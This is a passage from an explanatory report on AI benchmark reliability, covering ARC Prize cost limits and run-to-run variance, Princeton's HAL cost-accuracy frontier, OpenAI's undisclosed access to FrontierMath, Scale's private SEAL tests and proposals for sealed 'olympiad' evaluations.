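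The fairest comparison on OpenAI's terms would need Sol's score on the hidden games with the same two features. If those features had tripled Sol's score, as they did on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, and Astra's gain would be about 78 points. This is a rough guess, because the hidden games are different and a harness rarely helps two models by the same factor.

Astra was far better than Sol at these games by either measure. But the misleading comparison exaggerates the improvement and hides how much of it ordinary Sol users could have gotten in July by changing two settings.

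The 99.9% figure is also the highest of six adapter scores, which averaged 98.3%. Choosing the highest makes little difference here because all six were close to the maximum. ARC Prize does not regard any of the scores as evidence of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world often lacks.

### A $10,000 limit and a $50,000 run

ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of each semi-private run to $10,000. All 12 Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. The policy still contained the limit in late November, with no exception for Astra, although it links to the Astra results. ARC Prize's post about Astra gives the costs but does not mention the limit.

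The more expensive runs therefore do not fit the published rule. The policy lets AI companies donate computing credits, which might explain how a small non-profit could afford the tests. But it bases costs on retail prices and does not exempt donated credits from the limit.

In June, ARC Prize noticed an earlier breach by Opus 4.8, which had cost more than $10,000 to run and scored 1.5%. ARC Prize promised a firm maximum cost for each game, but has not said whether it applied one to Astra. In September, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000.

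The $10,000 limit matters because ARC Prize counts unfinished tasks as failures. If every game had cost the same, that amount would have paid for about 21 of the 55 games in Astra's best standard run and 29 in its best adapter run. Scoring the remaining games as zero would have given totals of roughly 24% and 53%. If one model had to stop at the limit and another did not, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the size of the budget.

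### What one run leaves uncertain

ARC Prize runs each test configuration only once, which makes its scores less certain. The small number of games also adds uncertainty. For 55 games, each scored between 0 and 100%, the standard error of a score of 62.7% could be as high as 6.5 points.

The rest comes from the model's own randomness, which may matter more in a game than in a set of separate questions because a wrong guess about the rules can spoil every later move. In the game dc22, Opus 4.8 finished three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth while it switched between five contradictory theories. Getting stuck on the fourth level of a five-level game loses 60% of the score. On another attempt, the model might start with a better theory and finish.

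Server problems can also affect a single run. ARC Prize left out the ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort because requests kept timing out, and Land's run coincided with repeated failures on OpenAI's servers.

The main findings about Astra still hold, because its 55-point lead over Sol and the 36-point gap between the two harnesses at maximum effort are too large for luck to explain. The smaller differences are much less certain. Astra's scores at the top two effort settings on the standard harness were only 3.4 points apart, and one or two games could reverse their order.

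Opus 4.8 set a record in June by beating the best score at launch by about one point. A single game is worth up to 1.8 points, so about half a game would account for that lead. Even Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness could be partly luck. If the two models' results on the 55 games correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap could be almost 6 points, and the lead would just miss significance at the usual 95% level.

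Repeated runs are expensive, but ARC Prize already pays for many runs of the same model at different effort settings. At retail prices, the 12 Astra runs cost about $359,000. ARC Prize could have run Astra at maximum effort eight times on each harness for slightly less.

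## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: reporting cost beside accuracy

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a lead comes from a better model or from more spending. A group at Princeton University made this argument in 2024 and then built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which lists a dollar cost next to every score.

### Cheap retries against elaborate agents

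The group's 2024 experiment used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which an agent can run on its code before it submits an answer. The score comes from separate tests.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran three published agents that had reported some of the best results. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. LDB debugs code that fails the example tests, and LATS explores several alternative solutions. The team compared them with three much simpler methods:

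- Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same, but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 so that later attempts vary more.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

The table shows average results over five runs at April 2024 prices. Every method except escalation used only GPT-4.

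| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0 | $134.50 |

Warming matched LDB's score at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored slightly lower than a single attempt. Because developers had not compared their agents with simple retries, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the reported gains. They accepted that these techniques might still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

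Retries help when an agent has some way to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves 30% of tasks in one attempt would solve 83% if allowed up to five, without any change to the model. It would make about 2.8 attempts per task on average.

Real attempts are not independent. GPT-4 gained only 2.4 points from retries on HumanEval because it tends to fail the same problems again, and code that passes the example tests can still fail the final ones. But gains can be large when a model starts from a low score. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, went from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million.

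### The cost-accuracy frontier

Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks at $2 per task, and agent B solves 82% at $20 per task. The cost of a solved task is the cost per task divided by the share solved:

A: $2/0.80 = $2.50

B: $20/0.82 = $24.39

Suppose agent A costs $200 to run on 100 tasks and agent B costs $2,000. If B solves two more tasks than A, each extra task solved costs $900. That might be a good price for finding a dangerous flaw in medical software, but not for sorting a customer email.

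A user who can recognise A's failures can get B's accuracy for much less. Running A on all 100 tasks and B on the 20 that A fails costs $600, less than a third of the price of running B on all 100. B solves 82 tasks in total and A solves only 80, so B must solve at least two of the 20 that A fails, bringing the combined total to at least 82.

An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier, if no other agent is better on cost or accuracy without being worse on the other. A and B are both on it, because A is cheaper and B is more accurate. An agent that solved 79% at $5 would not be, because A is both cheaper and more accurate. The frontier rules out worse choices like this one, but choosing between A and B still depends on how much a solved task is worth.

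HAL uses a stricter version that allows mixtures. A user can send a share q of the tasks to one agent and the rest to another, which gives

accuracy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₂

cost = q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₂

where a and c are each agent's accuracy and cost per task. An agent is off HAL's frontier if some mixture of other agents is more accurate for the same money. One option in the mixture is to use no agent at all, which costs nothing and solves nothing.

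### How HAL tests agents

HAL separates the harness from the testing system, which assigns tasks, records every call to a model, counts tokens and calculates the cost. The testing system can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models at tasks from nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Before HAL, researchers had used the same harness to test four or more of these models on only two of the nine benchmarks.

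The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven. The harness also affected costs. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with the Browser-Use harness and scored about two points lower.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning improves accuracy. They ran four models at a lower and a higher effort setting, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of them, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties.

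Chance would also produce a result like this if effort made no difference. Without ties, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would go each way, with a standard deviation of 3. Most configurations ran only once, and some of the benchmarks have only about 50 tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra effort brought no dependable gain, but weak evidence that it did harm. The high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not apply to much longer reasoning.

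### CORE-Bench and HAL's pause

In CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's nine benchmarks, an agent receives the code from a published scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. The costs and automatically graded scores in the table come from HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. The cost per solved task is calculated by dividing the total cost by the number of the test's 45 tasks that the agent solved.

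| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | HAL Generalist | 4 | $2.05 | $0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CORE-Agent | 9 | $12.55 | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 35 | $87.16 | $2.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 19 | $168.99 | $8.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 23 | $412.42 | $17.93 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest cost per solved task because it solves only four tasks, probably among the easiest, and spends very little on the other 41. That low figure is of little use to someone who needs those 41 tasks solved.

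Nine of the page's 49 entries are on the simple frontier, but only the first three in the table are on HAL's stricter one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, which solved 62.2% of tasks for $68.33, narrowly misses the stricter frontier because sending 26% of tasks to DeepSeek V3.1 and the rest to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code should solve 62.8% for $67.76. With 45 tasks, the standard error of such a score is about 7 points, so luck can easily determine whether an agent is on the frontier.

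Opus 4.5's two entries show how much a shared harness can distort a comparison. The HAL team first tested the model in CORE-Agent, the harness it used to compare models on this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and its score rose from 42% to 78% while the cost fell by almost half. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team's account from December 2025, reports that the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The team suspects that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hindered them.

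Carlini also found grading errors. The team accepted valid answers that the automatic grader had rejected and dropped one task that no one could still reproduce because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Opus 4.5's score rose to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The team had kept a second set of papers undisclosed in case this happened and said it would now start testing agents on them.

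By November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* site listed 26,597 attempts, but the team had paused adding new models. None of the top entries used a model newer than Opus 4.5. The team now focuses on reliability, including whether an agent behaves consistently and safely. Accuracy doesn't capture some of these differences. For example, an agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets a zero, the same score as one that declines to answer.

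Old benchmarks can still be useful for this work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses CORE-Bench as a case study of what to do with a benchmark that developers would normally retire. Two agents that both solve 95% of the tasks can differ greatly in cost.

### What o3-preview cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model, now known as o3-preview, on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, using about 170 times as many tokens for the higher score. ARC Prize calls the cheaper setting "high efficiency" and the more expensive one "low efficiency", so "high" and "low" can mean opposite things in different accounts.

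Sources give different costs because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and it twice changed which model's price it used. The token counts stayed the same, at 33.5 million for the cheaper run and 5.7 billion for the more expensive one. Multiplying them by each price gives these costs.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
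|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

The last row matches the current figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which uses the price of o3-pro. The earlier prices come from the cost of the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles. Willison recorded that cost as $6,677 in December 2024, and ARC Prize later multiplied it by ten.

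Press reports give rounded versions of the March estimates. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the cheaper setting at about $200 per task. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the more expensive setting rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000. It quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop, who considered o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, a closer match for o3 but "still a proxy".

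ARC Prize has not updated its whole table. The cheaper run on the public puzzles is still listed at $66,772, or $167 per task, based on the March price. At the December 2025 price, it would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task.

The leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, so the choice of price could decide whether a result qualified. The cheaper semi-private run cost $2,680 at the latest price but would have cost $20,100 at the March price.

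The last few points were very expensive at any of these prices. At the December 2025 price, the 1,024-sample run cost about $453,000 more than the six-sample run and solved about 12 more puzzles. That is roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle.

Customers could not buy this performance either. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the public version was a different model with less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this score off the leaderboard because the model tended to answer the easier puzzles first.

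By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, described this as a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. The gain would be about 2,900-fold using the March 2025 price for o3-preview, and about 290-fold using the original price. It is very large in every case, but its size depends on a price for o3-preview that nobody ever paid.

### Twenty cents or $31 per puzzle

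The ARC-AGI-2 results from 2025 cover an even wider range of costs per solved task, as figures from Chollet and colleagues show.

| System | Score (%) | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the Kaggle competition | 24 | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54 | $31 | $57 |

The startup Poetiq's harness uses a refinement loop, in which the system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback and improves it. ARC puzzles suit this method because each includes solved examples, which a program can use to check a proposed rule before applying it to the test grid. The example tests in HumanEval serve the same purpose.

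Poetiq's harness raised the score by 23 points and the cost 38-fold, or about $131 for each additional puzzle solved. The gain is far too large to be explained by chance on 120 puzzles. But in a table that lists only scores, it would look the same as a gain from a better model at the same price.

NVARC's costs aren't fully comparable with Gemini's. NVARC ran offline on the private puzzles, and its figure is the cost of the computing. Gemini's figure comes from Google's retail prices, which also have to cover the company's other costs and any profit.

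Extra reasoning can also be wasted. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Tokens, prices, time, hardware and budgets

Unlike dollar costs, token counts don't change when a company changes its prices. But a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model, and models divide text into tokens differently. In HAL's results, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team measured tokens, but only one when it measured dollars. Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens at the time, compared with $10 for GPT-5.

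Retail prices show what a buyer pays, but they can change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after releasing it. It later charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

HAL's CORE-Bench costs ignore discounts for repeated input, so they can be much too high for long tasks. An agent sends much of the same history to the model at every step, and OpenAI charges 90% less for input that it has recently processed and stored. If an agent sends GPT-5.2 a million input tokens and 900,000 of them are repeats, the full price is $1.75, but the discounted bill is about $0.33.

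In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues recommended publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices. HAL's benchmark pages let readers enter their own prices. Recalculating accounts for price changes, but it doesn't make tokens from different models equivalent.

Running time matters to a user waiting for an answer, but it understates the total work when some of it is done in parallel. The larger o3-preview run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one but took only 11 times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3. HAL's timings are unreliable because it runs many tests at once, and busy servers slow some of them down.

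Hardware is the most direct measure of computation if the developer names the machine. CompressARC, a tiny neural network that learns each ARC puzzle from scratch, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 with about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card. Anyone with that card can check the claim. Companies rarely give such details for commercial models, and substitute measures can mislead. Mistral, a French AI company, promoted a model with a chart that used the number of active parameters as a stand-in for cost. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

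A fixed budget avoids some of these problems. In its leaderboard notes, ARC Prize gives the Kaggle limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, so no team could win by spending more during the test. But a fixed budget doesn't show how well a system would do with more money, and it rewards teams for doing expensive work before the test begins.

### Spending outside the published cost

NVARC's $0.20 per puzzle doesn't include the cost of training on the generated puzzles its system relied on. The cost per task for o3-preview also leaves out its training, which included 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Two systems can therefore have the same accuracy and running cost even if one developer spent a thousand times more on preparation.

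Whether this matters depends on how much people use the system. Kapoor and colleagues paid once for an automatic search for better prompts on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The new prompts cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% with similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. A company with millions of customers can ignore such a one-time cost, but on a test with 120 tasks it could exceed the running cost.

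Published costs also usually leave out failed trials. If a developer privately tests 20 setups at $500 each and publishes the best, the leaderboard shows $500 for a result that cost $10,000 to find. HAL's team, however, disclosed that it had left 44 of 186 runs out of its main analysis and discarded customer-service results that cost about $1,000 after finding test tasks in the harness's example file.

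Companies charge for a model's private reasoning but often don't show it. The bill indicates roughly how much the model wrote, but not whether it made one long attempt or compared many short ones. ARC Prize knew that o3-preview had produced 1,024 samples per puzzle but could only speculate about how the model worked. OpenAI also doesn't publish the token budgets behind its effort settings.

Some newer leaderboards disclose more of the setup. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which measures how code quality declines as an agent keeps extending a program, lists the harness, its version, the effort setting and the cost per checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran in OpenAI's Codex at extra high effort and cost $3.84 per checkpoint. The table has no column for training costs or the number of setups tried before the published run.

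## FrontierMath: who holds the hidden questions

Readers can recalculate a published cost but not a score on hidden questions. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to cheat, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser instead of the developers, because they can't check whether the answer key is right, whether the organiser graded fairly or which companies have seen the test.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, strained that trust. The public did not learn that OpenAI had supported the benchmark until six weeks after its release, or that OpenAI could read most of the problems and solutions until more than two months after.

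### A sponsor named six weeks late

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop hundreds of new problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The answers are large numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

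On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A few hours earlier, Epoch had posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

A January 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch had told them to keep the problems out of email and online editors, which gave the impression that no AI company would see the problems.

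Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

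Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or the funder's access to the problems. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits it did not do so consistently.

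### What OpenAI promised

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way.

McAleese's statement covers more because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It can tune experimental versions of its model to the scores or base new training problems on the solutions. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Meyer (2025) in *Fortune*, wanted OpenAI to disclose how much it had used such "data augmentation techniques".

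Outsiders could not check either assurance. A contributor to FrontierMath doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody could tell whether OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter answered that breaking a written contract would at least carry more legal risk. A third commenter thought McAleese's statement plausible because mathematicians had begun writing the problems only around September 2024, which left little time to use them for o3.

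### What the hold-out set can show

Epoch's safeguard was a hold-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, so that scores on it could be compared with scores on the rest. It wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's 25% score in December 2024. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed the result but that Epoch could not yet vouch for it. In April, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The released o3 was a different model with less test-time compute, and OpenAI's December announcement had also included a second score of 10% or less. Epoch's result therefore isn't evidence of cheating, but it doesn't confirm the 25% score either.

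Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) provides the first usable detailed comparison. By then the benchmark had a harder section, Tier 4, with research-level problems. The table shows what OpenAI could see and how its GPT-5.4 Pro model scored.

| Section | Problems | Statements OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see | Score where OpenAI had the solutions (%) | Score on the hold-out (%) |
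|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52 | 42 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25 | 55 |

The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. On Tier 4 the gap runs the other way. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a difference at least as unlikely as this would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight of the Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

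These results make a large leak unlikely but can't exclude a moderate one. On Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. If a model able to solve 42% of the problems had memorised a fifth of the answers OpenAI could see, it would score about 54% on the problems with visible answers, and the difference would fall short of significance more often than not. OpenAI also had the statements of all the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI worked on those problems in other ways.

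OpenAI had a clear conflict of interest because it paid for the test, had access that its rivals lacked, and announced a record score before the public knew about that access. This isn't evidence that OpenAI misused the problems, and the later comparisons give little reason to think it did. But those comparisons cover later models, so they can't settle whether it misused the problems for o3.

### Wrong answers in a hidden test

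The secrecy also hid errors in the problems. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

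By then Epoch had been publishing scores for 19 months. Outside mathematicians could inspect only a few sample problems, whereas anyone could look for faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left the ranking much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. So a company without OpenAI's access could reach the top, although OpenAI may still have benefited from its access.

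### Epoch's new access rules

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark, but Epoch alone owns a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so there were no solutions to leak. Epoch keeps only the verifiers private, which are the programs that check a proposed solution.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that any party can buy access to the verifiers and that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Epoch AI promises on the project's main page, *FrontierMath*, that no buyer will get exclusive access. A buyer can still use a verifier for feedback, but a model that finds a valid solution this way has usually made a real discovery.

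Another benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), needs no secrecy. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Epoch published them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A model has $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture, with no internet access, and a program checks its proof. Outsiders can inspect both the questions and the checking software.

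Such a test becomes less useful as people solve its problems. By 29 October, they had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may train on those proofs. Epoch's answer is to drop the solved problems when it compares such models, which would already leave 51.

### SEAL and Meta's stake in Scale

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k and SWE-Bench Pro, relies more on secrecy in its SEAL leaderboards. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes their launch in 2024 with four private tests of roughly 1,000 examples each, covering code, Spanish, detailed instructions and school mathematics. People judged which of two models gave the better answer in every test except mathematics.

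Scale AI lists a model only "the FIRST TIME when an organization encounters the prompts". The rule protects the ranking from companies that record the prompts during a first test. But read literally, it also means that Scale needs new prompts before it can rank a company's next model, and scores from different sets of prompts are hard to compare.

Outsiders can't check how strictly Scale AI applies its first-time rule. At launch, the company promised to publish its methods and said it planned to have trusted third parties review its work. A later version of its site describes a mix of private and open datasets but keeps the rule.

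Scale also sells training data to AI companies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) warns about the risks of having private data suppliers run evaluations. A customer might buy training examples that resemble the test because the same company, and perhaps the same workers, produced both. The customer's model would then have an advantage even if Scale had never disclosed a test question.

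In June 2025, Meta bought a non-voting 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale now ranks the models of Meta, its largest outside investor, against those of Meta's rivals. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score on Scale's public SWE-Bench Pro board in September 2026.

That lead is not evidence of favouritism, because Scale had not listed Anthropic's strongest models on that board and anyone can rerun the public tasks. Outsiders cannot check results on SEAL's private tests this way, so the same conflict of interest matters more there. ARC Prize does not show its hidden tasks to any donor.

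### Private content, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that organisers should keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that turns marks into one score. The design is an account of what the benchmark should measure, with evidence that it does.

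Their argument for private content draws on economic models of incentives. For example, a developer that knows a test will count only algebra will put all its effort into algebra. If the organiser instead says it will choose at random between a scoring formula that favours algebra and one that favours geometry, a cautious developer will work on both. In one of the models they cite, this kind of uncertainty can beat the best fully open scheme, provided the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the organiser does.

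Publishing a test's design helps readers understand what a score means. Without it, a test sold as a measure of general intelligence could consist mostly of programming questions without outsiders noticing. Truong and colleagues' closest example of the right balance between secrecy and openness is the SAT, the American university admission test. Its organiser keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

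They also rate four AI evaluations, including a face recognition test run by NIST, the US standards institute.

| Evaluation | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition test | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| HELM | Low | High | High |

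These ratings are the team's judgements, and the paper's case rests on argument and examples rather than an experiment. The table also complicates that case, because it rates trust in NIST as high even though NIST's design is only moderately open. Truong and colleagues attribute this largely to NIST being a government body with no commercial stake, so independence may matter as much as openness.

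Epoch kept FrontierMath's problems private and explained publicly what they were for, much as Truong and colleagues recommend, yet readers could not tell that one developer had the solutions or that many answers were wrong. The economic models, as the paper presents them, concern an organiser and a developer, and don't cover an organiser that shows the test to one developer and hides it from the rest. Truong and colleagues call for openness about who defines a benchmark, but an organiser would also have to disclose who paid for it, who owns it and who can see which parts.

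### A sealed exam for language models

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose keeping the test secret only until it is over, like the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their event would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of answers, the time limits and the scoring policy. They don't reveal what kinds of task will appear.
2. People propose tasks for four to six weeks. A small committee takes another four weeks to choose, check and seal them. It then publishes a hash of the encrypted file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents.
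3. Developers have four to six weeks to enter. They must freeze their models before anyone evaluates them. The organisers run open-weight models themselves, while other companies commit to a fixed version on their own servers.
4. The organisers run every entry in one harness over one or two weeks. If they fix a bug in the harness, they rerun all the entries.
5. They publish the results and, within two to four weeks, the tasks, scoring code and harness.

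A developer could still build 27 variants and enter its favourite, but its choice would not inflate the result because it would have no scores on the sealed tasks to guide it. Once the tasks were published, outsiders could find wrong answers within weeks and search for overlaps with known training data. Had Epoch published the FrontierMath problems after the first round, mathematicians could have started correcting them right away.

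The organisers would still need to be trustworthy before the event. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the tasks after sealing, but someone could still have leaked them. Cruz and Aji therefore want strict conflict-of-interest rules and separate groups to choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. They also want a separate ranking for models on companies' own servers, because a promise to freeze a version can't rule out hidden tools or a secret switch to another model.

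The main drawback is that each set of tasks can be used for only one event, and good tasks are expensive. A commenter on LessWrong roughly estimated the cost of FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million. If the tasks changed each year, the organisers would also be unable to measure progress between events unless they reran older models on the new tasks.

A first event would have 5 to 10 kinds of task with 100 to 500 questions each. Even with thousands of questions, the choice of task types could decide the winner. If one model's lead over another varies between task types with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), its average lead over ten types has a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions each type contains. Cruz and Aji recommend publishing the score for each task as well as the total.

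Nobody has yet run their olympiad, but a project called First Proof (2026) came close in October. It gave five AI systems ten research mathematics problems and 24 hours each, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions over two days, and the project published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and system logs the following week.

Unlike the proposed olympiad, First Proof allowed different harnesses. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. With only ten problems, chance could account for a difference of two. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. That gap is too large to be chance, but without a shared harness it is unclear how much of it came from the model.

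## Audits of many leaderboards: chance, ageing and practical value

First Proof had only ten problems, too few to distinguish a system that solved nine from one that solved seven. Most leaderboards have hundreds of tasks, but the gaps at the top are often below one percentage point, so chance can decide the order there too. Several audits in 2026 measured how often this happens. Others examined how benchmarks become less able to distinguish the best models, and whether higher scores lead to more useful work.

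### Correcting the winner's score

The winner's curse can occur even without the private testing that Chatbot Arena allows. If ten companies each entered one model in the same 500-task test, and every model's true success rate was 75%, the top score would average about 78% if the models' errors were independent and about 77% if they had a correlation of 0.5.

Xu and colleagues estimate this excess from a leaderboard's own results by simulating other selections of tasks. They start with a table that has a row for each task, a column for each entry, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. For SWE-bench Verified, the method works like this:

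1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Score all 173 entries on these tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its original score on all 500 tasks from its new score. The difference tends to be positive, because an entry that comes first has usually been lucky in the draw. Do the same for second place, third place and so on.
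4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
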